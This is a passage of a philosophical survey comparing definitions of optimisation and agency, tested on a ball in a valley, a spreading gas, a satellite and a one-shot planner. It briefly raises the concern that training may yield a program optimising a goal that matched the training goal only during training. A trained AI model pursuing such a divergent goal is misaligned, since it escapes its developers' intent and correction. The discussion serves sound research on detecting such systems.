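Wentworth shows that minimising the average length of a state's description is equivalent to maximising the average of a utility function u, which gives each state a number for how good it is. If the code's probability for a state x is proportional to 2 to the power of u(x), the length of x's description is a constant minus u(x), so a shorter average description means a higher average utility. Every utility function has a matching code, at least when the number of states is finite.

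That result helps relate two ways of measuring success, but it doesn't determine which code to choose. Another code gives its shortest string to one particular heap of bricks. Under that code, the builders make things worse and a careless demolition crew might do very well.

In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Altair took up the most extreme case, in which the ranking puts whatever state a system happens to end in at the top. If there were a million equally probable states, the system would score about 20 bits. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists the same puzzle and says that it isn't a serious threat but that a good definition has to clear it up.

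Altair's solution comes from coin tossing. A fair coin is as likely to land heads 20 times in a row as to produce any other sequence of 20 tosses, yet 20 heads make us suspect the coin. Suppose that one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. After 20 heads, our coin is about 100 times as likely to be one of these as to be fair. A jumbled sequence could also come from a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But there are about a million possible sequences, so even if one coin in 10,000 is rigged to produce a particular sequence, it is very unlikely to be this one. The fair coin remains the better explanation by about 10,000 to one.

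We should suspect optimisation only when the final state is special enough that an optimiser explains it better than chance does. Altair proposes measuring this with Kolmogorov complexity, so that states with shorter descriptions count as more special. This addresses the problem of choosing an arbitrary final state as the target, because a typical disordered state has no short description.

It leaves other problems unsolved. A grain of salt that crystallises from a drying puddle has a very regular structure, which chance explains poorly but ordinary chemistry explains well. Altair told a commenter that the compression should be lossless, so the description has to cover every detail. For a finished house, that includes the random motion of all the air molecules the builders warmed up.

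A note in the draft suggests that optimising for any computable target will show up as a fall in Kolmogorov complexity. That can't be right if we compare the end state with the starting state, because filling a blank notebook with a novel makes it much harder to describe. The novel is easy to describe only in comparison with random letters, so we again have to decide what to compare it with. Another draft, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, begins to apply the idea to whole trajectories but stops after distinguishing rankings that have a lowest state from those that don't.

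Altair thinks that the choice of ranking causes little trouble in practice, since people who measure optimisation usually have some goal in mind and don't worry about machines that pursue random rankings. Altair also gives a reason to expect real targets to be simple. If an optimiser stores its target inside itself, the target must have a much shorter description than the whole system, because the optimiser is only a part of that system. This argument applies well to builders with a blueprint, but not to a marble in a bowl or a knife in a kitchen drawer, where nothing stores a target.

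## 2020 to 2026: conditions on how the target is reached

Builders would put up a different house if someone redrew their blueprint, but a ball in a valley has nothing comparable to redraw. We can't see this difference by watching each system reach its target once, so several people have proposed conditions on how a system gets there or what it would have done in other circumstances.

Four cases are convenient for testing a definition of optimisation: the ball in the valley, a gas spreading evenly through a box, a satellite coasting in orbit, and a one-shot planner. The planner is the robot that works out every movement for building a house and then carries them out with its sensors off. Most people would want a definition to exclude the first three and include the planner. The basin-and-target definition includes the ball and excludes the planner, and whether it includes the gas depends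 on how we count states.

### A new target from a tiny change

In *The ground of optimization*, a system is retargetable if a microscopic perturbation can turn it into an optimising system with a different target set. Flint's example is a robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot. Changing a few bits of its memory makes it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling into an ordinary valley is not retargetable, because no microscopic change to the valley makes the ball settle in a different place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

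Flint offered retargetability as one of three ways to "quantify" optimising systems, alongside robustness and duality, not as a requirement. The ball is an optimising system even though it isn't retargetable. But making retargetability a requirement is tempting because it clearly separates the robot from the ball.

A ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys would then seem to qualify, since the lightest touch decides which valley it ends up in. But the touch affects only that one descent. If someone later puts the ball on the other slope, it rolls into the other valley, as before. By contrast, after someone edits the vase robot's memory, moving the vase around the room doesn't bring back the old target. We can exclude the ridge by requiring that, after the small change, the system goes to the new target from nearly everywhere that used to lead to the old one.

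A railway yard with a switch can satisfy this requirement. Suppose wagons roll down a slope, through the switch and into siding A. Once someone throws the switch, every wagon ends up in siding B, including any that a worker pushes back up the hill. Throwing the switch moves the rails several centimetres, which is not a microscopic change, but if a computer controls the motor, changing one bit is enough. The yard is therefore retargetable, although its wagons only roll downhill, like a ball in a valley, and a movable rail sets their route.

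Some people would count the railway yard as an optimisation process. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that water flowing downhill isn't one because nobody can retarget it, whereas a change of environment redirects natural selection. Someone replied that water can find the low point of any surface we shape. The first commenter would count iron balls on a table if magnets underneath could change where the balls settled, and the railway yard seems no different.

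A digital thermostat is retargetable because a few bits of memory hold its setting. An old thermostat with a stiff dial isn't, strictly speaking, though it may control the room's temperature just as well. The room from the discussion of Nagel, with a constant heater and no thermostat, is retargetable if a computer sets the heater's power, since raising the power from 1,000 to 1,250 watts makes the room settle at 25 °C instead of 20 °C. So the condition depends on how small the controls are and doesn't distinguish a room with a regulator from one without.

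It can also exclude good optimisers. An engineer could store the vase robot's goal in a hundred places and have the robot follow the majority of the copies. Changing one or two bits would no longer retarget the robot, but the robot would be no worse at moving vases.

The ball, the gas and the satellite all fail the condition. Changing one bit of the planner's goal makes it build a different house, but the planner also fails, because Flint's wording requires the altered system to be an optimising system and the planner wasn't one to begin with. If we drop that requirement, the planner passes, but so does the program that only writes 7, because someone can easily make it write 8.

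### An engine and the thing it works on

Flint uses "duality" to mean how far we can divide a system into an engine that does the optimising and an object that it optimises. The robot and its vase divide easily. Flint suggests that such systems may tolerate many changes to the object but few to the engine. For example, the robot can still find the vase if someone moves it, but a small fault in the robot can stop it altogether.

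The tree doesn't divide in this way. Natural selection may have produced it, but doesn't drive its growth from within the plot of ground. DNA is a better candidate because a small change to it can disable a tree, but every cell has its own copy, and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint concludes that a tree has no engine. Requiring duality would therefore exclude the tree.

Wentworth at first liked the idea of recognising an optimiser by its fragility, but then thought of the AI mentioned earlier as a counterexample, because it keeps working when a server fails. That AI would still be the engine and the rest of the world the object. Flint agreed that duality is therefore a poor test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

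The fragility test also wrongly counts the valley as an engine that optimises the ball's position. The ball still reaches the bottom if we move it anywhere else in the valley, but it may not if we dig a pit halfway down the slope.

Another commenter suggested finding the engine with a measure of "individuality", which is how much information a set of parts carries about its own future beyond what its surroundings carry. The atoms of a robot score well because the robot's present state is a good predictor of its next one. The atoms of a rock also score well, because they will be in nearly the same arrangement tomorrow. The measure therefore seems better at finding objects that hold together than at finding engines.

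Wentworth also doubted that a tree's lack of a separate engine rules it out as an agent. Its branches grow towards light and its roots towards water, and it drops its leaves when the seasons change, all of which may require some model of its surroundings. Wentworth credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with the open question of whether everything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

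The gas and the satellite have no plausible engine. The one-shot planner divides cleanly into an engine (the robot) and an object (the house). It passes if we require only this division, but fails if the engine must also cope with changes to its object, because the robot doesn't detect a missing wall.

### Steering an unknown world

Kosoy's condition for agency, optimisation plus learning, requires a system to succeed across a class of universes "without knowing in advance in which universe it was placed". Kosoy says this idea underlies the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how systems learn from rewards.

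A commenter on Filan's bottle cap example had used a similar idea, imagining a superintelligent cap, with tiny manufacturing arms, whose only aim is to stay on the bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, while the intelligent one would stay on in all of those and many more, including when people were trying hard to remove it.

Success in many circumstances isn't enough to show learning, however, since a ball rolls to the bottom of any smooth bowl with a single low point. Learning means using what happened earlier to do better later.

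Suppose a door has 1,000 levers and only one opens it. A system that remembers which levers it has tried needs about 500 pulls on average, while one that picks at random and remembers nothing needs 1,000. If the door relocks after each opening and the right lever stays the same, the first system opens it ten times in about 510 pulls and the second in about 10,000. Both eventually open the door from any starting state, so the basin and the target do not distinguish them.

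Ashby's homeostat learns a little by this standard, because it keeps the wiring that worked, but it has no record of the wirings that failed.

Someone has to choose the class of universes, as with the class of problems for testing a solver. Kosoy also sets aside traps, which are worlds where one wrong move does permanent damage, so no system can learn to avoid that move by trial and error.

The ball, the gas and the satellite fail Kosoy's condition, and so does the one-shot planner, which relies on a description that somebody has given it. The condition is for agency, not optimisation in general, so these exclusions aren't mistakes. But it doesn't explain why Wentworth's algebraic solver is an optimiser.

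### What a good regulator contains

A system may need particular internal workings to succeed in many circumstances. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that goal-directed agents must acquire a model of their world to reach a certain degree of flexibility. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the agent's model with bounded error. A condition on behaviour, like Kosoy's, may therefore pick out many of the same systems as a condition on internal workings.

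An older result of this kind is Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator always makes the same response to a given state, and they treated this pairing of states with responses as the model. *General agents contain world models* rejects the pairing as meaningful evidence of a model. By Conant and Ashby's standard, a ball in a bowl models the bowl, since each position has its own restoring force.

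The internal model principle, from control theory, is more exact. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, a controller can hold a quantity exactly at its target despite a given class of outside signals only if it contains a copy of whatever generates those signals. For a disturbance that jumps to a new level and stays there, the copy is an integrator, which keeps a running total.

The heated room, for example, loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. Suppose its controller supplies 1,000 watts plus 200 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C. When the air outside is at 0 °C, the room settles at 20 °C. If the air outside drops to −10 °C and stays there, the room settles at 18 °C, where the heater supplies 1,400 watts and the walls lose the same amount. The controller can't bring the room back to 20 °C, because at that temperature it would supply only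 1,000 watts.

An added integrator slowly raises the power while the room is too cold and lowers it while the room is too warm. The power stops changing only when the room is at exactly 20 °C. By then the integrator has added the 500 watts needed to offset the extra ten degrees of cold outside, and this stored value is the controller's model of the disturbance.

We could make this a condition on optimisation by requiring a system to return to its target while a disturbance continues. The ball in the valley fails because, with the stiffness used earlier (10 newtons per metre), a steady sideways push of one newton makes it settle 10 centimetres from the bottom. A gas in a box with one warm end also fails, since it stays thinner at that end. A satellite doesn't return even after a single push, and the planner with its sensors off doesn't respond to the disturbance. Except for the planner, these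 results match the verdicts most people want, but the condition would also exclude the simple controller, which keeps a room fairly warm.

The ball meets the assumptions of the internal model principle if nothing disturbs it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) sets out those assumptions, one of which is that the whole system eventually enters a target set and stays there, whatever state it starts in. This is close to Flint's definition, with every possible state in the basin. If the ball's environment never changes, the principle requires only a model of something constant, which is trivial.

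Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept cases like this. They prove that whenever a system can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. These beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation rather than to the system itself. This allows the theorem to accommodate apparent counterexamples, but it also means that requiring an optimiser to have a model doesn't exclude the ball.

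*The Algorithmic Regulator* concludes that good regulation is evidence that the regulator and the world share information, so that a description of one helps to shorten a description of the other. This conclusion is weaker than requiring an exact copy, and it does not assume that the system is linear or that anyone has separated the source of the disturbances from the thing under control.

### Looking at the computation

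Ngo wanted to define optimisation by the computation a system does instead of by its outcomes. He preferred a vague but correct definition to a precise but wrong one, and his first attempt was that an agent is an optimiser if it does "planning via abstraction towards some goal".

Filan had called for something similar when he raised the bottle cap example in 2018, for a practical reason. Someone training a program by trial and error might unknowingly produce one that does its own optimising, towards a goal that matched the training goal during training but may not afterwards. Filan wanted people to be able to discover this from the program's workings before they ran it. To apply a definition based on where a system ends up, they would have to run the program or work out what it would do.

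Deciding which workings to look for is harder. Filan's example was gradient ascent, which we recognise as optimisation because each step improves on the last. The formula −b/2a has no such steps. Looking for a search through options also excludes the formula, along with the guided missile that plans by explicit formulae. *Selection vs Control* points out that an earlier article on programs that learn to optimise considered only systems that select among options and ruled out those that steer. Demski doubted that this was the right choice.

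A commenter on the bottle cap example proposed that an optimiser must detect the state of some system, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect what it detects to how it acts in a way that tends to raise some objective. The cap fails because it detects nothing and can do only one thing. The liver detects the state of the blood but not of the bank balance, so it does not count as optimising the bank balance, which neatly resolves Filan's other example. Rising bubbles are less clear. They move towards lower pressure, and they count as optimisers only if we say that they could have gone another way. The commenter accepted this vagueness, but it also affects the ball in the valley.

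Ngo's version does better on the four cases, because the one-shot planner plans before it moves and nothing in the ball, the gas or the satellite does any planning. Ngo's version can also distinguish the planner from a machine that replays the same movements from a recording, although the two would look the same to anyone watching the building site.

Ngo's definition excludes evolution, a drawback he noticed at once. Evolution is many people's standard example of optimisation without a mind, but mutation and survival involve no plan and no representation of a goal. Flint's definition may include evolution. The Johns Hopkins reader suggested taking the basin to be every arrangement of matter on a planet that counts as living, and the target to be the arrangements where the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. On this account, the reader added, evolution didn't optimise for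 intelligence, but happened to roll into a valley that contained it. Ngo thought his definition would probably need broadening to include evolution, but any version that doesn't require a plan must exclude a ball rolling into a valley on other grounds.

### What would have happened otherwise

Under another kind of definition, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly scrambled. Filan used the bottle cap and the liver to show that such definitions include too much. In 2024 he used a different kind of case to show that they also exclude too much.

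*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a well-known type of example about moral responsibility. Alice decides to kill Bob and shoots him. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has implanted a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the killing, although she would have shot Bob whatever she decided.

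In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go quite well, thinking about what each move would lead to and choosing moves that make a win more likely. Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, stands unseen behind him and will take over if Filan starts playing badly or vanishes. Suppose Filan has a 60 per cent chance of winning and Shin would have a 99 per cent chance. Removing Filan would then raise his side's chances, so under the definition he isn't optimising to win and, if anything, is optimising to lose.

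A commenter on the essay disputes the case, arguing that if the player's goal were really for their side to win, failing to hand over to Shin would be a shortcoming, and that perhaps we should say the player is optimising to win unaided. The commenter admits that redescribing goals this way could make anyone an optimiser of exactly what they do, and so restricts the move to simple goals. The commenter also admits that the player may not know Shin is there.

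That admission seems to decide the matter in Filan's favour, as the reply's own example shows. A different Alice, who loves paintings, has lived all her life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She is obviously not trying to destroy paintings when she presses it. To reach that conclusion, we have to judge her by what the button would do in the worlds her evidence supports, and by that standard the Go player is trying to win too. But we then have to decide how likely each of those worlds is. If we use the same probabilities for everybody, people with other expectations look foolish. Otherwise, we have to find out what Alice herself expects.

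Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the Go case, at least against a weaker opponent. The definition applies to everyone in the room together, and having Shin standing by makes a win even more likely. But it would give the same result if Filan fell asleep after the first move and Shin played the rest.

Flint's own example of a ball and a robot can produce a Frankfurt-style case. If the robot carries the ball down a clear slope, the ball reaches the bottom, as it would have without the robot. Gravity is the backup here, the same role that Shin Jinseo plays. We could compare the outcome with a world that lacks both the robot and its backup, but then we have to decide what counts as a backup, and without gravity there is no valley floor for the ball to roll to.

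Scrambling the ball, the gas or the satellite is a useful test, but removing them is not, since an object that doesn't exist is never in its target set. The ball passes because its material, scrambled into a heap of filings, would stay on the slope. The gas fails because it is still evenly spread after its molecules are scrambled. The satellite also fails, because its rearranged parts would keep orbiting as a cloud of debris. The planner passes unless another robot is ready to take over.

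### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time:

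0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, choosing right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that learns of the change starts choosing left. The mouse should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Changing the ice for every run counts because the mouse can learn from repeated trials, but a single unexpected slip doesn't, because the mouse has already chosen. Kenton and colleagues express this by pairing each variable with a second one that describes how the first depends on the others. The experimenter alters one of these descriptions, holds the others fixed, and sees whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes.

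They add a check to exclude things that respond to a change without responding to its consequences. The experimenter cuts the action off from everything it affects and repeats the test. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the position of the cheese would give it no reason to change its rule. A variable counts as a decision if its rule responds before the cut but not afterwards. They prove that the method finds the right decisions and goals under assumptions including that agents always choose the best available policy and don't switch between equally good ones for no reason.

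The ball doesn't meet the definition, because it would roll the same way even if rolling had a different effect. If a machine lifted the whole valley by a metre every time the ball rolled a centimetre lower within it, rolling towards the bottom would take the ball further up, but the ball would still roll towards the bottom. The gas would also spread, and the satellite would coast, whatever the effects. The planner does meet the definition, because it would work out different movements if someone told it in advance that its left motor runs backwards. It can't adapt once it has started, but the definition doesn't require that.

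This is what the one-shot solver needed, and it improves on the test that changes the problem before the run. A program that doubles its input passed that test, because 2n is always the right answer to some problem. It fails the additional check, since it still prints 2n when its output affects nothing. Unfortunately, the formula −b/2a fails for the same reason. Its input describes only the curve, so it gives a new answer for each new curve even when the answer has no effect. We can count it as part of an agent only if we include the programmer, who wouldn't have written it if the answer had no use.

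Kenton and colleagues make the same argument about a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so they don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so they count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning usually doesn't count as an agent once training ends, because nothing can change it any more, but the training process does count. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

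However, the test's result depends on where we draw the boundary, as with the satellite's thrusters. By the same reasoning, the rock in the pipe becomes part of an agent if a plumber chose it, and the satellite does if we include its engineers. But the test can include evolution, which a requirement of planning excluded, because natural selection would eventually change how snakes strike if a quick strike stopped catching frogs.

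Kenton and colleagues also point out that Flint's account gives no way of finding the agent within an optimising system. They doubt that retargetability can identify the agent, since changing almost any variable changes the outcome. Their own method can find the agent, but only after someone has chosen the variables.

### Scores and verdicts

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a policy is, based on two ways of producing one. The first picks a policy at random from all possible policies. The second picks a random reward function, which gives points for certain states or moves, and then picks a policy that is nearly the best at earning those points. A policy's score is how many times more likely it is to come from the second method than from the first.

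Suppose the ball's valley is a row of ten squares, and a policy assigns "left", "right" or "stay" to each square. There are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. Suppose also that the only reward functions are for being in one particular square. The policy "go to square 7 and stay there" then has a one in ten chance under the second method, so it scores about 5,900. A ball that rolls to the bottom at square 7 follows this policy. The gas also scores high if its states are the numbers of molecules on the left. The satellite keeps orbiting, so it scores high only if rewards can be for moves as well as states.

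*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes up Flint's worry that we can find a ranking to fit any system. If a utility function can reward a system for each of its actions, we can always invent one that its behaviour maximises. The proposed measure avoids this by using only variables that exclude the actions, such as the state of the world. This rules out the most contrived goals but not simple ones like being low down, which describes the ball's behaviour very well. The paper also suggests including a neural network's internal states, which might help more because a ball has nothing comparable.

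*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance. For example, if random stacking produces a 40-centimetre tower and a model is able to build a 100-centimetre one, it scores 0.5 for building a 70-centimetre one. This separates lack of effort from lack of skill, which is useful for a language model. But a ball whose only ability is to roll downhill would also score 1, because it makes full use of that ability.

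These scores depend on what a system does, and Kenton and colleagues had already criticised an earlier behavioural measure for including the rock in the pipe. The table lists the verdicts on the four cases, with Nagel's independence condition for comparison. Under Nagel's condition, the gas gets the same verdict as the marble, because widening the opening between the halves of the box changes the flow, just as making the bowl steeper changes the force.

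| Condition | Ball in a valley | Gas spreading out | Coasting satellite | One-shot planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basin and target alone | Yes | Depends on how we count states | No | No |
| Independent variables (Nagel) | Only as revised | Only as revised | No | No |
| Retargetability | No | No | No | Yes, if it need not recover from disturbances |
| Separate engine and object | No, unless the valley is an engine | No | No | Yes |
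| Learning | No | No | No | No |
| Exact return under a lasting disturbance | No | No | No | No |
| Planning towards a goal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Better outcome than with its parts scrambled | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless it has a backup |
| Would adapt to different effects | No | No | No | Yes |
| Likelier under random rewards than by chance | Yes | Yes, if we count molecules on each side | Only if rewards can be for moves | Yes, if its plan suits a simple reward |

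*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such condition or score can be objective. It claims that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system, and that accounts based on internal mechanisms, like behavioural ones, have trouble separating goal-directed systems from others. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

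Several of the verdicts support this, since they change with the boundary, the choice of states or the kinds of reward. Once those choices are made, though, the verdicts are matters of fact, just as a train's speed has only one right answer once we choose to measure it against the ground. Someone has to choose the ice, the cheese and the mouse's steps as the variables, but anyone can then find out by experiment whether the mouse changes its rule.
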